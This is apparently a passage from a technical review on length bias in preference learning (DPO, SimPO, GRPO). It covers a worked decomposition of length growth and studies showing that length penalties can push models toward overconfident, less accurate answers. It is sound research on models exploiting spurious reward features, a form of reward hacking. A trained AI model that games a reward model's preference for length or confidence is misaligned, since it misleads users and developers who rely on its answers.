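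SimPO depends heavily on dividing the log probability by response length. Without a reference model, long responses start with much lower summed log probabilities than short ones, so a long preferred response needs a very large increase to exceed a short rejected one. When Meng and colleagues removed the division, the length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9% for one Mistral model and from 32.1% to 19.1% for another, and the models wrote long, repetitive text. This shows that a loss without a reference model needs some correction for length, but not that ordinary DPO, which has one, needs it too.

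The division has a cost that the usual justification overlooks. Suppose length-normalised DPO fits the true preference classifier on every pair. Differences in normalised reward then equal differences in true reward, so for some constant $c$,

$$\frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = r(y) - c$$

Solving for the trained model gives a new target distribution:

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; e^{|y|\,(r(y) - c)/\beta}$$

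The constant $c$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. In ordinary DPO, the corresponding constant scales every response's probability equally. Here $c$ is multiplied by $|y|$, so length appears in the optimum.

Suppose there are four equally likely responses, two of length 1 and two of length 2. Each length has one good response (reward +1) and one bad response (reward −1). With $\beta = 1$, the probabilities sum to 1 when $c \approx 0.594$.

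| | Short, good | Short, bad | Long, good | Long, bad | Long in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| DPO target | 44% | 6% | 44% | 6% | 50% |
| Length-normalised target | 38% | 5% | 56% | 1% | 57% |

Labellers in this example don't care about length, and DPO's target keeps long answers at 50%. The correction for length raises them to 57%.

Whenever reward varies but has the same distribution at every length, the normalised target produces longer responses on average than the starting model. The share of responses with length $\ell$ changes by a factor of $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{\ell(r-c)/\beta}]$. The logarithm of this factor is zero at $\ell = 0$ and convex in $\ell$. Since the shares must still sum to 1, some lengths must gain probability and others lose it, so the logarithm must be negative at shorter lengths and positive at longer ones.

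In effect, each response has its own penalty, $\beta/|y|$. At $\beta = 5$, apart from the constant, a 100-token response has the target weight that ordinary DPO would give it at $\beta = 0.05$, and a 500-token response has the weight it would get at $\beta = 0.01$. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* similarly describes length normalisation as reducing $\beta$. Adding length normalisation to that paper's method significantly lowered scores on Arena-Hard and the conversation benchmark MT-Bench.

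Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, show that most of SimPO follows from an objective that rewards high scores and variety and uses no reference model. SimPO's division by response length does not follow from that objective. They describe it as a practical addition that makes the weight on variety depend on each response's length, and they view length normalisation in DPO the same way.

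### Why normalised losses often give shorter answers

In practice, length normalisation tends to shorten answers, the opposite of what its target would suggest. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* credits length-normalised DPO with more concise responses. The SamPO experiments included a variant that averages log ratios over each response, then multiplies by the mean length of the pair. It reduced Tulu 2's answers to 283 tokens, compared with 372 for DPO. (This variant's scaling changes from pair to pair, so the formula above doesn't apply to it exactly.)

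If these models were close to their targets, normalisation should usually have lengthened their answers, unless true reward fell with length. Normalisation shortened them instead, which is further evidence that training ends far from the optimum. The choice of loss affects length mainly by changing the path that training takes and how the network generalises.

Normalisation doesn't remove length from the gradient either. In the earlier invented model, training can change only the chance of stopping after each token, which starts at 1 in 75. If a 90-token response beats a 50-token one, DPO's bracket, taken with respect to the log odds of stopping, is $-(90-50)/75 \approx -0.53$. With normalisation it is $1/90 - 1/50 \approx -0.0089$. Both are negative, so training with either loss makes the model stop less often. The normalised value is much smaller, but developers use a larger $\beta$ with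 normalised losses. If $\beta$ is 75 times larger, matching a typical length in this example, the normalised value becomes −0.67, slightly larger in magnitude than DPO's.

SimPO's effect on length varies widely. In the SamPO experiments, it lengthened Tulu 2's answers from 262 tokens to 336. But Pythia's replies after SimPO training on HH averaged only 15 tokens, and it often gave replies such as "Sure!". SimPO's TL;DR summaries averaged 32 tokens, and some were ungrammatical.

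In *REFA*, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) propose an explanation for such premature endings. They conjecture that, for some coherent responses, a model's average certainty per token rises with the response's length. To support this, they plot UltraFeedback responses and show that the average negative log probability per token falls with length for both a Mistral and a Llama 3 model. SimPO tries to give rejected responses a low average log probability. If the conjecture holds, shorter responses have a lower average, so they argue that a model can reduce the loss by cutting bad responses short instead of learning what is wrong with them.

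The plot supports the conjecture better than it supports the shortcut. Training can't shorten the rejected responses in a fixed data set. It can raise the chance of stopping partway through a response, which makes the rest of it less likely, but that would also lower the reward in a loss that sums over tokens. The mechanism may matter more when developers repeatedly sample new responses from the model.

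REFA penalises the probability of the end-of-response token at the end of each training response, in proportion to how much shorter that response is than the longest one for the same prompt. Strengthening this penalty made answers longer, and a moderate setting gave the best quality. Another version rewards stopping near a chosen number of tokens, and strengthening that reward moved the average length towards the target. These results show that training can control length through the probability of stopping, without changing the preference labels.

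### GRPO and the division by response length

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a reinforcement learning method that developers often use to train models on mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, scores them, and subtracts the group's average score from each. The result, called the advantage $A(y)$, is positive for better-than-average responses and negative for worse ones. In its original form, GRPO then divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. Leaving out some details that limit the size of each step, the update is

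$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{A(y)}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

With an advantage of −1, each token in a 100-token wrong answer receives a push of −0.01, while each token in a 1,000-token one receives −0.001. Among correct answers, short ones receive the stronger push per token. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this problem in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and argued that it artificially lengthens responses, especially wrong ones.

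This is a fault in the gradient estimate. If the aim is to maximise expected reward, the correct gradient has the same form without the division by $|y|$. Subtracting the average score, $b$, normally does not bias the estimate, because $b\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)] = 0$. After the division, the subtracted term becomes $b\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[1/|y|]$, which is generally not zero. The update then follows the gradient of $\mathbb{E}[(R(y)-b)/|y|]$, where $R$ is the score and $b$ is held at its current value. For an answer with a below-average score, $(R(y)-b)/|y|$ is negative, and making the answer longer brings it closer to zero even if the score stays the same.

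Suppose a model is equally likely to give a correct answer of 100 tokens, a wrong answer of 100 tokens or a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens. If training can adjust each answer's probability separately, the correct gradient lowers the probabilities of both wrong answers at the same rate. With GRPO's division by length, the short wrong answer loses probability 3.25 times as fast as the long one, so a growing share of the wrong answers are long.

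Liu, Chen and colleagues corrected this with a version called Dr. GRPO, which removes both the division by length and a separate division by the standard deviation of the scores in each group. In their experiments, this method used fewer tokens while maintaining performance on reasoning problems.

In both DPO and GRPO, the gradient of a response's log probability is a sum over its tokens. Critics of DPO blame this sum for length bias and propose dividing by length, but DPO's update is the exact gradient of its loss, and dividing by length changes the loss and its optimum. GRPO does divide by length, which makes its update a biased estimate of the gradient of expected reward. That bias can't explain all of the lengthening in models trained to reason, since among correct answers it favours the shorter ones.

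## How observed length growth can be divided among its causes

Preferences, estimation error and optimisation error can all contribute to length growth. Two intermediate lengths separate their contributions, the average length under the labellers' actual preferences (the true target) and the average length under the learned reward (the learned target).

### Three differences that add up to the growth

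Writing $\bar L$ for average length, the growth splits exactly:

$$\bar L_{\text{trained}} - \bar L_{\text{start}} = \underbrace{(\bar L_{\text{true}} - \bar L_{\text{start}})}_{\text{preferences}} + \underbrace{(\bar L_{\text{learned}} - \bar L_{\text{true}})}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{(\bar L_{\text{trained}} - \bar L_{\text{learned}})}_{\text{optimisation error}}$$

Suppose a hypothetical model writes answers of 100 or 200 tokens equally often and is then trained with $\beta = 0.1$. Labellers prefer the long answer 51% of the time, but the reward model predicts 55%. Training then slightly overshoots the learned target.

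| | Long answer preferred | Share of long answers | Mean length | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 50% | 150 | – |
| True target | 51% | 60% | 160 | +10 |
| Learned target | 55% | 88% | 188 | +28 |
| Trained model | – | 95% | 195 | +7 |

Excess length makes up 35 of the 45 tokens of growth. An estimation error of four percentage points accounts for 28 of those 35, because a small $\beta$ amplifies errors as well as preferences.

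The differences can also have opposite signs. If training had stopped early, at an average answer length of 170 tokens, optimisation error would contribute −18 tokens. Answers would have grown by only 20 tokens, and a developer might conclude that the reward model was nearly right, but further training would then lengthen the answers.

The same labels and the same four-point error can also produce very different splits, depending on $\beta$.

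| | Tokens from preferences | Tokens from estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 1 | 4 |
| β = 0.1 | 10 | 28 |
| β = 0.05 | 19 | 29 |
| β = 0.01 | 48 | 2 |

At $\beta = 0.01$, even a 51% preference takes the target almost to the 200-token maximum, so the error can add little length. A statement such as "most length growth comes from estimation error" therefore applies only to a particular $\beta$ and range of possible lengths.

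*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) similarly splits a different quantity, the error in the RLHF objective's value, into three parts: sampling error from finite prompts and responses, error from a shift in the reward, and error from estimating and clipping the KL penalty. Clipping could make a model overshoot its learned target. If the penalty stops rising once a response has become much more likely, training can raise that response's probability further than the exact penalty would allow.

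### Why the split depends on convention for DPO

RLHF has a separate reward model, so its learned target is well defined. If DPO's implicit reward is treated as the learned target, optimisation error is always zero, because any model is the exact optimum of its own implicit reward, as Lamparth and colleagues prove.

Suppose DPO produced the model that averages 195 tokens. It writes long answers 95% of the time, so its implicit reward gap is $0.1 \times \ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 0.294$, which corresponds to a 57.3% preference for the long answer. Of the growth in length, 10 tokens then come from preferences, 35 from estimation error and none from optimisation error.

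Another convention uses the reward that best fits the labels. If the labels favour the long answer 55% of the time, the learned target is again 188 tokens, and the last 7 tokens count as optimisation error. This is closer to the everyday meaning of "optimisation error", since more training on the same labels would remove those tokens. But this convention needs a unique best fit, which DPO lacks when comparisons are missing. A third option uses the target of a separate reward model trained on the same labels, although the result depends on that model's errors.

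The implicit-reward convention could equally be applied to a model trained with PPO, which would then also have no optimisation error. Two researchers could therefore agree on every measurement of a DPO model, including its 35 tokens of excess length, and still disagree about whether estimation error or optimisation error caused the excess.

### Training with a known preference classifier

Measuring these differences requires the true preference classifier, which is unknown for human labellers. Zhang and Ranganath therefore used a model as the labeller. They trained a copy of Pythia 2.8B to choose between two answers, ran it on each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They also sharpened its preferences by multiplying the log odds by five, which turns a 60% preference into an 88% one. They used this model to relabel all the training pairs and later to score the trained models, so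 its probabilities were the true preferences by construction.

They did this for HH and OpenAssistant (OASST), a set of conversations with ranked replies. They made the starting models by fine-tuning copies of Pythia 2.8B on both the preferred and rejected answers. From each, they trained models with RLHF, DPO and fine-tuning on preferred samples, then measured win rates against the starting model on 100 test prompts.

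Knowing the preferences also allowed them to derive the win rate that perfect optimisation would give. If $W(y)$ is a response's chance of beating a random response from the starting model, and $s(y)$ is its average log odds of doing so, the expected win rate for RLHF and DPO on one prompt is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[W(y)\, e^{s(y)/\beta}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{s(y)/\beta}\big]}$$

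On OASST, fine-tuning on preferred samples and DPO with larger $\beta$ did about as well as expected. DPO with smaller $\beta$ did worse than expected, and RLHF did much worse than expected.

Errors in the learned reward were an obvious possible cause, so the researchers replaced the reward model with the judge itself, but the results got worse. The table gives win rates against the starting model for the RLHF objective. In the rows marked "with opponent", each response was scored by comparing it with one random response from the starting model.

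| | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH, learned reward | 54.6% | 69.4% | 63.9% | 70.5% |
| HH, learned reward with opponent | 56.9% | 68.7% | 54.6% | 51.8% |
| HH, true preferences with opponent | 48.6% | 50.3% | 55.1% | 42.0% |
| OASST, learned reward | 58.5% | 66.7% | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| OASST, learned reward with opponent | 60.4% | 73.1% | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| OASST, true preferences with opponent | 46.2% | 53.7% | 44.3% | 49.6% |

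Some of the harm came from the opponent, because its quality varies randomly and adds noise to the score. But even when both versions used an opponent, the true preferences did worse in seven of eight settings. In five settings, the trained model lost to its starting model more often than it won. An exact optimum can't lose more often than it wins under the Bradley-Terry model, so optimisation was probably at fault.

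Extreme scores are a plausible reason, since sharpened log odds can be very large, while a reward model's scores are likely to be smoother. The researchers also trained on the probability of winning instead, which always lies between 0 and 1. On HH, the true preferences then did about as well as the learned reward, except at $\beta = 1$, and on OASST they did better in three of four settings.

Across all the penalised objectives tested, the best predictor of win rate was the training loss, which measures how well optimisation had gone. Its rank correlation with win rate had a p-value of 0.00008, compared with 0.13 for $\beta$ and 0.97 for the choice between true and learned preferences. A p-value shows how clearly an association stands out from chance, not how strong it is. If the test covered all 72 settings in the paper's main comparison, a p-value of 0.00008 corresponds to a correlation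 of only about 0.45, which leaves much of the variation unexplained.

The experiments measured win rate, and the paper doesn't report response lengths. The results suggest that optimisation error can be large, at least for a small model trained with standard PPO settings. They don't show whether this error makes answers longer or shorter, because a model could fall short of its expected win rate by writing too much or too little. Replacing $W(y)$ with the length of $y$ in the formula would give the expected length, so similar experiments could measure the error's effect on length.

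### Why a fixed test set can't certify a correction

Most evidence about estimation error comes from corrections to the reward, which researchers often check on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues call this set the audit distribution and contrast it with the responses that the trained model writes. A correction can remove all of the reward's dependence on length in the audit distribution but leave some in the trained model's responses. It can also shift the model towards another spurious feature, an effect they call reward bias substitution.

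Their proof uses a simple case in which each response has a length, a level of confidence and a quality, all in standard units. The true reward is quality alone, but the learned reward is the sum of all three. A correction removes length from that sum. If the starting model's responses follow a normal distribution, removing length lowers the average of every feature under the target by that feature's covariance with length, divided by $\beta$. The effect of the correction therefore depends on how features vary together in the starting model's responses, and this pattern may differ in the test set.

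The proof uses four starting models. The changes below are for $\beta = 1$ and a correlation of 0.1, though the proof only requires this correlation to be small.

| Length's correlation with confidence | Length's correlation with quality | Change in length | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
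| 0 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

All four cases have the same test set and the same two rewards, so any score computed on the test set is the same in each case, even one that uses the true reward. Average length also falls by exactly the same amount in each case, but the correction succeeds in the top row, does harm in the bottom row, and changes confidence in the other two.

In the bottom row, the correction removes all of the excess length, but quality falls. This is because the uncorrected reward had moved the model further from its starting point than the true reward justified, and some of that extra movement happened to improve quality. The correction is therefore harmful if success is measured by quality, but under the full RLHF objective with the true reward, including the KL penalty, it is an improvement in all four cases.

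Lamparth and colleagues also prove that comparing responses from models optimised with and without the correction can distinguish the outcomes, if researchers measure both true reward and the other spurious features. The conclusion applies only to the features measured.

They also tested published corrections by having five reward models each choose the best of 64 answers. Huang and colleagues' correction cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across AlpacaEval answers pooled from different prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones a reward model chooses between, it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. A different correction, which removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal representation, brought the same-prompt correlation closer to zero for all five models.

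Before correction, same-prompt correlations between length and reward-model score on AlpacaEval ranged from −0.06 to 0.17, whereas Singhal and colleagues found 0.55 to 0.72 in 2023. The prompts and answers differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that newer reward models' scores depend much less on length.

### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

To look for substitution in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO against a recent 8-billion-parameter reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens and ran each setting four times. They tested the models on TriviaQA, which asks trivia questions without answer options, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. For TriviaQA, the models also had to output a confidence level.

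| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answer has higher confidence than wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

With the larger penalty, answers became shorter, more confident and less often correct. MMLU scores held steady, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked. Training without a penalty didn't change accuracy or confidence, so the penalty must have caused the changes in both.

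Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as pressure moving from length to confidence. This is plausible, because reward models tend to score confident answers higher and hedging makes answers longer. However, the gap between confidence and accuracy widened by 19 percentage points, and lower accuracy accounted for 15 of those points. They also didn't test whether the reward for confidence had increased among the trained model's answers. The accuracy figure is uncertain too, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%.

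The experiment also provides little evidence about removing excess length, because training without a penalty added only 12 tokens, perhaps partly due to a 256-token limit. The smaller penalty returned answers to about their original length, and its effects on confidence and accuracy were at or near the edge of statistical significance. The clear damage came from the larger penalty, which made answers 22 tokens shorter than the starting model's.

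These models were probably not close to their targets either. The run used $\beta = 0.02$, so one extra point of reward multiplies a response's weight in the target by $e^{50}$. GRPO rescales scores within each group, which changes the effective $\beta$, but 600 training steps were unlikely to reach a target nearly that sharp. The experiment illustrates the same risk but doesn't test the theorem, because the proof concerns exact optima.

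### Thirty corrections, none certified

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning, many of them about length. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own best-of-64 tests. Another twelve reported better outputs after optimisation but didn't track enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate the correction's effect on output quality. None of the 30 measured confidence in the trained model's outputs.

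This is a demanding standard, and failing to meet it doesn't mean that a correction failed. Still, one of Lamparth and colleagues' re-readings weakens earlier evidence about DPO. On TL;DR with $\beta = 0.05$, Park and colleagues' length penalty lowered the win rate from about 56% to 45% or less. Park and colleagues described the drop as not statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant. With 256 answers per model, a drop of 11 points is about 2.5 standard errors. At least at that setting, the penalty probably removed some useful text.

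### Inferring a cause from a successful correction

If a correction shortens answers without making them worse, that is only weak evidence that the extra length came from an error in the reward, as the two-length example shows. Suppose two models both grow from 150 to 188 tokens at $\beta = 0.1$. Model A's labellers prefer long answers 55% of the time, so all of its growth comes from preferences. Model B's labellers are indifferent, but its reward model wrongly estimates 55%, so all of its growth comes from estimation error.

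Deducting 0.2 from the reward of every long answer returns both models to 150 tokens. This fixes an error in B but overrides the labellers' preferences in A. A's labellers should prefer the uncorrected model's answers only slightly more often than B's do, 51.9% of the time compared with exactly half. It would take about 2,700 comparisons for a gap of 1.9 points to be two standard errors from zero, so an evaluation with a few hundred would probably show no loss of quality in either case.

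A length penalty can also compensate for optimisation error. If training overshoots its target, the penalty may bring answers back to the right length even though the original reward was accurate. The corrected reward would then be wrong, and a better optimiser using it would produce answers that are too short.

Corrections are more informative when they clearly improve quality, as several of the reward-model corrections did. An improvement suggests that the original reward or its optimisation was at fault, but it doesn't show that the fault involved length, because a method that changes how a reward model learns can also improve other parts of the reward.

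### A test that would separate the causes

A direct test would measure all four average lengths instead of inferring them from the effect of a correction. Researchers would start with a known reward, such as a judge model whose preference for length they can set. They would use the judge's probabilities to label pairs of responses, then train a reward model on the labels and a language model against that reward model.

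The starting and trained lengths need only sampling and counting. For the two targets, researchers can draw $n$ responses to each prompt from the starting model and reweight them:

$$\bar L_{\text{target}} \approx \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(y_i)\, e^{r(y_i)/\beta}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{r(y_i)/\beta}}$$

This estimates the average length under the true target when $r$ is the known reward, and under the learned target when $r$ is the learned reward. Using the same responses for both gives a more precise estimate of the difference. To sample from a target instead, one can draw many responses and pick one with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Lamparth and colleagues point out that the distribution of the chosen response converges to the target as the number of responses grows.

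Reweighting fails when a few responses carry nearly all the weight. If rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, then $n$ weighted responses have an effective sample size of only about $n e^{-\sigma^2/\beta^2}$. When $\sigma = 1$, the effective size of a thousand responses is about 370 at $\beta = 1$, 18 at $\beta = 0.5$ and essentially zero at $\beta = 0.1$. The experiment would therefore need a large $\beta$ or a known reward with a small spread. In the two-length example, rewards differ by only 0.2, so the effective size at $\beta = 0.1$ would still be about 63% of the original sample.

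Changing one condition at a time would then show where each kind of error comes from.

| Change | Expected result |
|---|---|
| More labelled pairs of the same kind | Estimation error shrinks if it comes from limited data, but not if it comes from confounding |
| Pairs with longer answers, or in which good answers are short | Estimation error shrinks if it comes from poor coverage or confounding |
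| Known reward used directly in training | Any remaining excess length is optimisation error |
| More training steps, or a different algorithm | Only optimisation error changes |
| Different β | Both targets move by amounts the formula predicts, and departures from them are optimisation error |

For DPO, researchers could train on the judge's exact probabilities instead of a single sampled label per pair. This would remove labelling noise and leave missing comparisons as the main source of estimation error. They could then add comparisons that include the trained model's own long answers. If the excess length disappeared, the missing comparisons would be the likely cause. If it persisted even after longer training, it would become more likely that the network cannot represent the target.

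Several experiments have done part of this. Zhang and Ranganath used known preferences, derived the expected result of perfect optimisation and varied $\beta$, but they didn't measure length or vary the amount and coverage of the data. Fisch and colleagues varied how often the longer summary won under a known reward and reported quality scores. In a 2025 experiment described by Lamparth and colleagues, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise and optimised a model against each. The reward models' accuracy predicted the quality of the optimised models only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for PPO.

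A simulation by Lamparth and colleagues comes closest to isolating estimation error. The simulated labellers valued three features of a response, which can stand for length, confidence and quality, but the true reward was quality alone. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry reward to 100,000 comparisons, repeated this 50 times, and used a formula to predict how removing length from the reward would change the target. In one case, the predicted change in confidence was −0.1563 and the average from the fitted rewards was −0.1566, so estimation error was negligible with plenty of data and the right form of model.

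The labellers in that simulation wanted the extra length, so growth towards their target would count as coming from preferences, even though the true reward gave length no value. The simulation also calculated the targets exactly instead of training a network, which rules out optimisation error. A full test would keep the known reward and add a real reward model, real training and a count of tokens at each stage.
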